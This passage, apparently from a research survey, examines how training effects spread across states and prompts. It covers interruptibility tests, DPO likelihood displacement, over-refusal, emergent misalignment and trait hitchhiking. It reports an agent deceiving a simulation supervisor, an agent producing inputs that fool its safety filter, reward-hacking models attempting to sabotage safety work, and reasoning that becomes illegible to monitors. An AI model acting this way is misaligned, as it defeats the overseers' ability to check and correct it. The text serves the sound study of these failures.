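No learner did what its designers wanted on both tasks. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the switch alone and drinks the whisky, and one that accounts for them does the reverse. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the intended behavior on both tasks by choosing which action the learner records. If Q-learning recorded the chosen action in the whisky task, it would learn to avoid the whisky.

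Even with tables, individual runs of the safe version of Sarsa fluctuated between pressing the button and leaving it alone in the off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate of 0.1. They chose a fixed rate because agents using the rates that the convergence proof requires were extremely slow to learn how much a permanent interruption reduces reward.

### Small grids and separate states

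Rainbow's success on the off-switch task shows that a network can behave as the tabular theorem predicts, but the conditions were favorable. The grid had at most 100 cells, and the network had 10,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, enough to treat every state separately. Rainbow's actions were all random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 1% only after 900,000 of the million training steps, so it probably visited every relevant state many times. Interference is unlikely to do lasting damage in such a task.

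Another test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how well these networks could separate states. Taking a shortcut to the goal lost the agent 30 points, but only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was there in half the runs, and the agent could see whether it was. Both agents learned to avoid the shortcut when supervised and take it otherwise. The designers wanted them to avoid it in unsupervised runs too, but they did not, because they also trained on those runs and learned that the shortcut carried no penalty there.

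The Rainbow and A2C agents did much worse in states they had not trained on. Both learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge, but when the researchers shifted the bridge by one cell for the test, average scores fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the run ended. The networks could distinguish familiar states, but the behavior they carried over to a slightly different layout was often useless or dangerous.

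Oversight by simulation also depends on how far a learner can separate states. In an experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 point more in either place. Doing the task in reality earns 2 points more than doing it in the simulation. But if the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points.

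Tabular Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places and was caught every time. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, where no one intervened. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, exploiting the flaw in reality but not in the simulation. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its runs.

The evolution strategy could deceive its supervisor only because its policy was free to act differently in two nearly identical situations, the simulation and reality. This is easy when the policy has a separate list of preferences for each state. Shared weights would tend to make behavior in the two situations change together, which would help the supervisor. But this help might not last, since the agents on the supervised shortcut learned to tell the two situations apart once the rewards gave them a reason to.

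### An interrupted cart

Richard Möhn ran a more demanding test in early 2017. Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa with eligibility traces, had to balance the pole in Cart-Pole, and an interruption ended the run whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Both learners were far from state-independent. They used linear function approximation with wave-shaped features that extend over the whole range of states, so an update at one position affected the estimates at nearly every other.

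Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* first reported that interruptions had a clear effect. Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps on the left of the center when interrupted as when not, and Q-learning two to three times as many. Möhn later marked this version as outdated and withdrew its conclusions. The results varied too much between experiments. In one, Sarsa(λ) spent 1.5 times as many steps on the right as on the left without interruptions, but four times as many on the left as on the right with them. In another, interruptions shifted it from the left to the right.

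Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the original interruptibility theorems, and Patrick LaVictoire had pointed out flaws in the method. A fair comparison was difficult because an interrupted cart spends no time beyond the 1-unit mark, so it can appear to favor the left even if it has learned nothing from the interruptions. The learners also used to choose the same action whenever two had equal values, which made their movements lopsided.

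The revised edition, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, fixed these problems and used ten times as much data. In the uninterrupted runs, Möhn now ignored everything that happened after the cart first crossed the mark. The remaining differences were small:

| Learner | Average position, uninterrupted | Average position, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 0.06 left of center | 0.12 left of center |
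| Q-learning | 0.07 left of center | 0.16 left of center |

Both learners moved slightly to the left, away from the interruptions. But the positions took a long time to settle. Möhn wrote that he had ended up with "more questions than answers", and he was not sure that the positions had settled enough to support a conclusion.

Even a clear shift would not have been evidence against the theorems, because they cover interruptions that replace the agent's actions while the run continues, whereas Möhn's interruptions end the run and the agent loses all further reward. For the learner, crossing the mark then has the same effect as dropping the pole, and tabular Q-learning would also learn to avoid it. Möhn listed a test with replaced actions among his ideas for further work.

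There is very little direct evidence on interrupted deep Q-learners. The clearest test is Rainbow on one small grid, where the theory's prediction held under nearly tabular conditions. Later drone experiments by Conrad, Panda and colleagues used larger problems and real overrides, but the harm they found had a different mechanism: it came from what the network's memory recorded during an override. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. That filter was itself a learned model, and the weakness was in how it generalized.

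None of these experiments tests the main concern from the mathematics, that interruptions in some states shift the mixture of training data and so change what a network learns about other states. A test would need a task in which interrupted and uninterrupted states share weights, and a tabular learner on the same task for comparison. Möhn passes on Joel Lehman's suggestion of training a second agent to decide when to interrupt the first, and rewarding it for making the first behave badly, which could make the test more severe. If harmful patterns of interruption exist, like the one that made the agent with a single weight "go" in the dangerous state, the second agent would be more likely to find them than interrupting at a fixed place would be.

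## Language models: penalties and refusals that change other answers

When a language model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt, its developers can penalize that answer in training or train the model to refuse the prompt. If the model learned about each prompt separately, one might expect this training to make the dangerous answer to that prompt rarer and change nothing else.

A table would protect the answers to other prompts, but it would not fully protect the other answers to the same prompt. The probabilities of all the answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so when a penalty lowers the probability of one answer, the combined probability of the others rises.

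### Refusing harmless prompts

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process. To study this over-refusal, Lu and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts also temporarily reached about 10%, although the model still answered them.

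The paper attributes the spread of refusals to the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. This kernel stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. If it causes over-refusal, lowering it before safety training should reduce the problem.

To lower it, Lu and colleagues added a short stage, called contrastive refinement, before safety training. Using 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts, they trained the model's first 13 to 15 layers to give the two groups different activations, and kept the later layers frozen. The training pushed hardest to separate the pairs that the model confused most. This stage took less than a minute of computing time. They then ran the safety training as before, which took about 20 minutes.

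The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused after ordinary safety training, and after contrastive refinement followed by the same training. The last row shows the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 27% → 2% | 34% → 7% | 21% → 7% |
| CoCoNot | 12% → 2% | 13% → 4% | 6% → 1% |
| OR-Bench | 28% → 17% | 66% → 29% | 41% → 15% |
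| OKTest | 25% → 14% | 13% → 6% | 11% → 8% |
| PHTest | 25% → 14% | 20% → 9% | 15% → 10% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% → 81% | 95% → 94% | 93% → 91% |

The XSTest results are the least informative, because the 250 lookalikes came from that test. The paper also gives inconsistent refusal rates for the smallest model on OR-Bench, with 17% in the table and 7% elsewhere for the same setting. Two language models that judged the responses both put the rate at 20%, which is closer to the figure in the table.

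Since the added stage is the only difference between the two versions of each model, it must have caused the improvement. The evidence that it worked by lowering the kernel is weaker. The stage also showed the models 250 lookalikes that ordinary safety training did not include. To test whether these examples explained the improvement, Lu and colleagues added them to the ordinary training data instead, which helped much less. On OR-Bench, the 7-billion-weight model still refused 47% of the prompts, and the smallest model refused slightly more than before. But contrastive refinement changes a model's activations in many ways at once, and the kernel measurements covered only the first token of the answer and 25 prompts of each kind. Answer quality also fell somewhat, with a language model judge preferring the answers of the two larger refined models only about 46% of the time.

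A tabular learner would have learned to refuse only the 1,000 harmful prompts in its training data. It would not have over-refused, but it would have been useless as a safety measure because a user could get around it by changing a word. The models handled most of the 938 harmful prompts in the safety tests safely, even though they had not trained on them, because refusal had generalized from the training prompts. Developers therefore need some interference between prompts, but it is difficult to control how far it extends.

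### Penalizing an unlikely answer

Penalizing one answer to a prompt can change the probabilities of the other answers to that prompt, even if prompts do not affect each other. Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and its developers penalize D. If D fell to 0.4%, one might expect the other answers to share the lost 1.6 percentage points in proportion to their probabilities, which would raise A to about 71%, B to 20.3% and C to 8.1%.

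A gradient step does something else. Ren analyzes the case in which the network's activations stay fixed and only its last layer learns. The penalty then changes the logits by

Δzᵢ = s pᵢ for A, B and C, and Δz_D = −s (1 − p_D),

where p is the current probability of each answer and s is the learning rate times the squared length of the activations. With s = 1, the logits change by +0.7, +0.2, +0.08 and −0.98. This gives the following probabilities:

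| Answer | Before | D penalized once | D penalized twice | A penalized once instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 59.6% |
| B | 20% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 28.1% |
| C | 8% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% | 0.08% | 2.3% |

The first penalty lowers D by only 1.6 percentage points, but A rises by 10.6. The other 9 points come from B and C, which nobody penalized. D has even less left to lose when the second penalty is applied, and A still rises by almost 9 points.

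This happens because there are two ways to lower an answer's probability under softmax. One is to lower its own logit, and the other is to raise the logits of its competitors. Raising the logit of the strongest competitor has the largest effect, so that is where most of the increase goes. For a small step, an unpenalized answer gains probability only if its current probability is greater than

Σ pⱼ² − p_D,

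where the sum runs over all four answers. In the example, this threshold is 0.537 − 0.02, or about 52%, and only A is above it. If the developers penalize A instead, the threshold is 0.537 − 0.7, which is negative, so all the other answers gain. A penalty on a common answer therefore works much as one would hope. The trouble comes from penalizing answers that are already rare, especially when the model strongly favors one of the others.

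This is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. A tabular learner would show it too, because the calculation involves a single prompt, and a table that stored four logits for that prompt would produce the same numbers. A penalty can therefore change other answers even when states are independent. If A is a refusal, squeezing is harmless or even useful, but if A is another dangerous answer, penalizing D makes the model worse.

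Ren shows that when prompts do share weights, squeezing at one prompt can also spread to others through the kernel.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

Developers rarely apply penalties alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

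where π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how far the model favors y⁺ over y⁻. If both start at 10% and fall to 5% and 1%, the loss improves, although the preferred answer has become half as likely.

This would not happen in a table. Suppose developers prefer C over D in the four-answer example. The reward for C and the penalty for D have equal and opposite effects on the logits of A and B, so the squeezing cancels. With s = 1, C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1 and the others stay the same, so C's probability rises from 8% to 19.3%. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that with one prompt, one-token answers and fixed activations, the preferred answer never loses probability.

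The same reasoning applies to longer answers if a table stores separate preferences for every partly written text. The two answers' updates cancel until the answers diverge. Where they diverge, the preferred token becomes more likely, as C did. After that, the states along the preferred answer receive only rewards. If each prompt appears only once in the data, every preferred answer becomes more likely.

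In real language models, preferred answers often become less likely during training, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts from two preference datasets. For 500 of these prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrased answers and random strings of words. They first trained the models for ten rounds on the preferred answers alone, then switched to DPO. With continued DPO training, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, even as the gap between them kept growing. Most of the other responses they tracked also became less likely, including random strings that had never appeared in the training data.

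The probability had gone to the tokens that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's most likely token at each position in a preferred answer. As expected from squeezing, the probability of these tokens rose steadily during DPO, and it also rose when the researchers replaced the preferred answer with random text.

Most of the drop in the probability of random strings must have come through shared weights. In a table, a random string could lose probability only at its beginning. After a few random words, the text so far would be a state that no training example had visited, so its list of preferences would not change. Ren attributes the fall in each preferred answer to the combined penalties on thousands of rejected answers to other prompts. Each penalty has little effect, but they all push probability toward the same few favored tokens. The squeezing also gets stronger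 as the rejected answers become rarer.

To test this, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before penalizing them, by including them in the first stage of training. During DPO, the tracked responses lost probability more slowly, and the favored tokens lost probability at the start. Before DPO, these models were slightly worse than ordinary ones, winning 47% of comparisons. After four rounds of DPO, they won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The slower decline supports the explanation, though the extra training could also have improved the answers in other ways. This remedy would be risky when the rejected answers are dangerous, because the model would first learn to produce them.

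Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, tried a gentler version on a model that describes images, reducing the weight of a penalty when the rejected answer was already unlikely. DPO already reduces its updates once it has separated a pair of answers, but they argue that it does so too late. Their method scored 142.6 on a standard captioning test, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. They also changed the training before DPO, but after testing each component, they attributed most of the gain to the reduced penalties.

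Penalties can also generalize in useful ways. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of rewards and penalties in DPO. The penalties had no clear effect on progress toward the target behavior when the data was of a familiar kind, but they affected it later in training when the data was of an unfamiliar kind. The paper suggests the penalties may help explain why DPO generalizes better than training on good answers alone.

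### One prompt is enough

Ren's explanation requires many prompts, but Razin and colleagues showed that the probability of a preferred answer can also collapse when training uses only one. Their prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement and take a single token as the answer. After a first stage of training on the preferred answers, they applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point.

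| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also several spellings of "yes" |

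In the first row, the probability moved to answers with the same meaning, so the change was harmless. In the other three rows, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning, which tended to happen when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

This happens because of how the model computes its logits. Each token has a list of numbers, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of this list with the network's activations. DPO moves the activations in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. Suppose each unembedding is a single number measuring agreement, with 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the activation by a multiple of −1 − (−2) = 1, toward agreement. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The gap between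 "No" and "Never" widens, as the developers wanted, but the model also becomes more likely to say "Yes".

Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on whether this effect is larger than that of the change in activations. If the activations stay fixed, only the unembedding effect remains, so the preferred answer cannot fall.

A table would have raised the preferred token's probability in all four rows. The model failed because all the answers depend on the same activations, so changing one answer's score changes others. The failure did not involve interference between states, since there was only one prompt and every answer was one token long. A model that kept separate activations for every prompt would therefore still be vulnerable, and Razin and colleagues assume separate activations for every text in their theory.

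This also limits what squeezing can explain. Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same phenomenon. But in the fixed-activation case that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, squeezing occurs when a penalty acts alone, and displacement is impossible when a reward accompanies the penalty. Ren accepts that the one-step analysis is insufficient, and argues that the cancellation stops holding over longer answers and many steps. The two explanations are compatible, since a training run with many prompts and long answers can involve both.

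### Refusal training that reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A separate model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a second model chose which one to prefer.

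Although the training aimed only at refusal, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The preferred refusals became less likely and harmful answers more likely, much as "Yes" had become more likely when the model learned to prefer "No" over "Never".

Some of the pairs consisted of two harmful answers, and training on such a pair would make one of them more likely even in a table. To see whether these pairs caused the drop in refusals, Razin and colleagues trained the models on each type of pair separately. Refusal rates also fell when both answers in every pair were refusals, although in a table this training would have made the preferred refusals more likely. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, for which a table's refusal rates would not have changed.

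They also developed a score to identify the pairs that cause the most displacement. It adds up the model's activations along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. In a test on general preference data, they divided pairs into equal-sized groups by score, and the preferred answers in higher-scoring groups always lost more probability. The number of words that differed between the answers did not predict the losses.

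Repeating the refusal training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding ordinary training on the preferred refusals also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering removes most of the data, which might itself limit the damage. The general preference test avoids this problem because all its groups were the same size, and it also links similar answers to displacement.

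Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully and that displacement is often harmless when many answers are acceptable, so these results do not mean that DPO usually makes models less safe. The risk is greater in refusal training, where changing a few words may nearly reverse an answer's meaning.

### Effects from other prompts

The refusal experiment combined changes within a prompt with changes from other prompts. Razin and colleagues separate the two mathematically for one-token answers. The effect of training on another prompt x̃, with preferred token ỹ⁺ and rejected token ỹ⁻, on the preferred token y⁺ at prompt x is proportional to

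[ 1(y⁺ = ỹ⁺) − 1(y⁺ = ỹ⁻) + π(ỹ⁻ | x) − π(ỹ⁺ | x) ] × (h_x · h_x̃),

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and h is the model's activations at each prompt. The inner product at the end is the last layer's part of the kernel, which would be zero in a table. In one part of the agreement dataset, it was positive for every pair of prompts in all three models.

When it is positive, training on another prompt can make the preferred answer less likely, even if the preferences at the two prompts do not contradict each other. Suppose the developers prefer "No" at prompt x and prefer "Yes" to "Maybe" at a different prompt. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 20% at x and "Maybe" 5%, the expression in square brackets is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so training on the other prompt makes "No" less likely at x.

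Rewarded answers can spread between prompts too. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability that a model would answer one question with the preferred answer to another during the first stage of their experiments, which used no penalties. This probability rose throughout training, though more slowly than the probability of the right answer. In a table, training on the second question could not have changed the model's answers to the first. Ren suggests this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model repeats a phrase that was correct in a different context.

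### From the answer to the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of harmful intentions. To keep it informative, a developer might penalize bad final answers but not the reasoning. The state-local argument suggests that the reasoning would then stay the same, because it and the answer occupy different states.

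But a penalty on the answer can change the reasoning even when the policy is a table. Policy-gradient training normally applies the same score to every token in a response, including the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's responses begin with candid reasoning and half with vague reasoning. The penalized answer follows candid reasoning 80% of the time and vague reasoning 40% of the time. With a penalty of 1, candid responses score −0.8 on average and vague ones −0.4, and the baseline is the overall average, −0.6. Training makes candid reasoning rarer because it scores below the baseline, although the developer penalized only the answer.

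Shared weights add a second route, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training that makes certain words less likely in the answer may also make them less likely in the reasoning. An experiment could isolate this route by updating the weights only on the answer's tokens. The same update to a tabular policy would leave the reasoning unchanged, so any change in a language model's reasoning would have to come from shared weights. If a bad plan no longer appeared in the reasoning but the model still carried it out, monitoring the reasoning would become less useful.

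*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* provides related evidence from 14 models. Three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a clear final answer. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Training that rewards only results can therefore result in models whose reasoning is much harder to read than their answers, even though the same weights produce both. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, and the paper did not test penalties. A tabular learner could also develop unreadable reasoning, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

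## Language models: rewarded behavior that spreads to other tasks

Refusal training mainly changes answers to prompts that look like the harmful prompts used in training. Other training has changed how language models behave on tasks that don't obviously resemble the training data. These changes must come through weights shared across tasks.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

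In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect at OpenAI using medical advice. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers to medical questions, then scored it on tests where 1 is the best result. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, as expected. But its scores also fell on three tests outside health: by 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, and 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior.

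The damage is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's activations on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that training caused on training prompts and on test prompts. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example, though a wider search might find one.

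A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, the models first learned about reward hacks from documents and then trained in environments where such hacks worked. The models reliably learned to exploit the loopholes, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests a common cause but doesn't show what it is.

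One explanation is that narrow training changes the model's persona, a general character that affects its answers on many subjects. Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that language models learn to imitate many characters from their original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on insecure code or bad advice might then strengthen a careless or malicious character that also appears on other tasks.

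The best evidence that a few internal features can control behavior on many tasks comes from experiments that change a model's activations directly. Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations that correspond to toxic or adversarial characters, and pushing the activations along those directions made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice suppressed features associated with explaining and advising, and that reactivating these features made the misaligned models behave well again. These experiments don't explain why training on a narrow task would change such features instead of something more specific.

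### What a shared parameter absorbs

A small example suggests an answer. Suppose a model can give a harmful or a harmless answer to each prompt x, and the log-odds of the harmful one are

z(x) = b(x) + c,

where b(x) is a separate parameter for each prompt, like a table entry, and c is a single parameter shared by all prompts. At first every b(x) is −4 and c is 0, so the probability of a harmful answer is 1.8% everywhere.

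If we train on one prompt until the harmful answer has a probability of 82% (log-odds of 1.5), b at that prompt and c each rise by 2.75, because every gradient step raises them by the same amount. At every other prompt, the log-odds rise to −1.25 and the probability of a harmful answer rises to 22%.

With ten training prompts, each b(x) is updated only on its own prompt, but c is updated on all ten, so c rises ten times as much as each b(x). The probability of a harmful answer on the training prompts now reaches 82% when c has risen by 5 and each b(x) by only 0.5. The rise in c also increases that probability to 73% on prompts outside the training data.

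| | Training prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Train on one prompt | 82% | 22% |
| Train on ten prompts | 82% | 73% |
| Train on ten prompts, without c | 82% | 1.8% |

Adding more examples of the same behavior therefore makes it spread more to other tasks. Either the shared parameter or the separate ones could produce the required answers, but the shared one changes more because more of the examples update it.

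No real feature affects all prompts equally. If c had only a fifth as much effect at some prompt, training on ten other prompts would raise the probability of a harmful answer there to just 4.7%, because the kernel between that prompt and the training prompts would be a fifth as large. This is one way emergent misalignment could be uneven across prompts.

### The Price equation

In these cases, the training data rewards or demonstrates bad behavior. But a behavior can also become more common when the reward doesn't depend on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this to selective breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

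Biologists describe such changes with an equation that George Price published in 1970. To apply it to a language model, let p(x, a) be the probability of prompt x together with answer a before an update, and p′(x, a) the probability afterwards. A score s(x, a) measures how strongly the answer shows some trait, such as flattery. The trait level T is the average score, and ω = p′/p is the factor by which the update changes each probability. With all averages taken over the old probabilities,

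T′ − T = Σ p′s − Σ ps

= E[ωs] − E[s]

= E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The last line follows because the new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The change in the trait is therefore the covariance between the trait and ω, the factor by which the update multiplied each probability.

Suppose a model's answers to one prompt are correct and flattering 30% of the time, correct and plain 20%, wrong and flattering 20%, and wrong and plain 30%. The reward depends only on correctness. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8. Flattering answers then rise from 50% to 36% + 16% = 52%, and this increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier. If training continues this way until all answers are correct, flattery reaches 60%.

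The derivation assumes that training doesn't change an answer's score. If the score comes from the network's internal activations, training can change it even for identical text. That change adds a second term, E[ω Δs]. Price's equation has the same two parts, which biologists call selection and transmission.

The equation also separates what a table can do from what requires shared weights. Training does not change which prompts the researchers use to measure the trait, and the probabilities of the answers to each prompt still add up to 1. The average of ω is therefore 1 at every prompt separately, and the change becomes

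T′ − T = Σ P(x) Covₓ(ω, s),

where P(x) is the share of prompt x in the test and Covₓ is the covariance over the answers to that prompt. After an update to a table, ω is exactly 1 for every answer to a prompt outside the batch, so that prompt's covariance is zero. In a network, ω is about 1 plus the change in log-probability, which Ren and Sutherland's formula relates to the kernel. A trait can therefore rise in a table on the prompts in the training data, but only shared weights can carry it to others.

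### Hitchhiking in a table

Soubki and colleagues first tested a table with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, or 8,192 prompt-answer pairs. All the answers to a prompt were equally likely at the start. Each pair had a randomly drawn quality, and a higher quality made a reward of 1 more likely. Each pair either had or lacked a trait. The researchers controlled how strongly the trait correlated with quality, but the trait itself did not affect the reward.

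They trained the table with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Each of the 2,000 updates used 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively, although the rewards were identical in all settings.

State independence therefore doesn't prevent hitchhiking. But this table could learn about every prompt, since each one appeared in about 250 batches on average. If 100 of the prompts had never appeared in a batch, the trait would have stayed at its original level on them, however strongly it correlated with quality.

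The sum of the covariances exactly matched the trait's rise and fall. The equation is an identity, so the two would match whatever caused the probabilities to change. The match is therefore not evidence about how training works.

### Copying a wrong hint

The language-model experiment measured a trait on questions outside the training data. A model with half a billion weights answered arithmetic questions with four answer options. In all but one training condition, the prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." These suggestions were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the suggestion. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and 8 responses to each question.

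To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 512 other questions, each with two versions that suggested different wrong options. Their sycophancy score was how often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the prompt suggested the other. A model that ignores the suggestions scores 0, and one that always follows them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training.

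The rewards explain why the result changed between 25% and 50% hint accuracy. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more than guessing, but copying one that is right half the time earns twice as much. Responses were also limited to 16 tokens, which left the model little room to work out the arithmetic.

Copying hints was a way to earn reward, even though the reward function did not mention hints. The floppy ears and the trait in the table, by contrast, merely accompanied success. The experiment is therefore closer to goal misgeneralization than to those examples, because a useful shortcut spread to cases where it fails.

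Each update used new questions, and the test questions also had differently worded hints, so the entire rise in sycophancy came through shared weights. But the sycophancy spread only from some arithmetic questions to others. Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking could also cause emergent misalignment, but they did not test whether a trait would spread to unrelated subjects.

They ran a second experiment on traits inside a network. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes activations into thousands of separate features, they picked 15 features of a model with 2 billion weights. Before training, five were the most strongly associated with correct answers to math word problems, five were the most strongly associated with wrong answers, and five were associated with neither. They then trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so training could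 not change the score of any given text.

Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active on held-out problems, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first five updates, although the model's accuracy on its training problems continued to improve. The five unrelated features stayed near their original levels overall. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore gave some indication of whether its activity would rise or fall, but did not predict by how much. The Price equation alone cannot predict even the direction.

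### Training beneficial traits

If narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks, it might also make the model better at them. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this in their main experiments. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks, and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law, education and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 working robots to make their lights brighter for a visit. A good response avoids risking the whole fleet for a cosmetic change. Each conversation had its own criteria for good and bad responses, which determined the reward.

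These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mixture of training data made up the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all on the standard mixture.

On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers also ran 53 independently constructed tests on topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

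Because the training data covered twelve domains, some tests might resemble it closely. The researchers therefore ran a stricter experiment in which they added only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. The table shows some of the results, and higher scores mean better behavior.

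| Test outside health | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

In the opposite experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations, and the model's scores on health tests still rose. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the transfer from health to other subjects initially surprised them.

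Another control separated the effect of the conversations from that of the reward. The researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. This model made no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits made significant gains on seven. The improvement therefore came from which responses the training reinforced rather than from exposure to difficult conversations.

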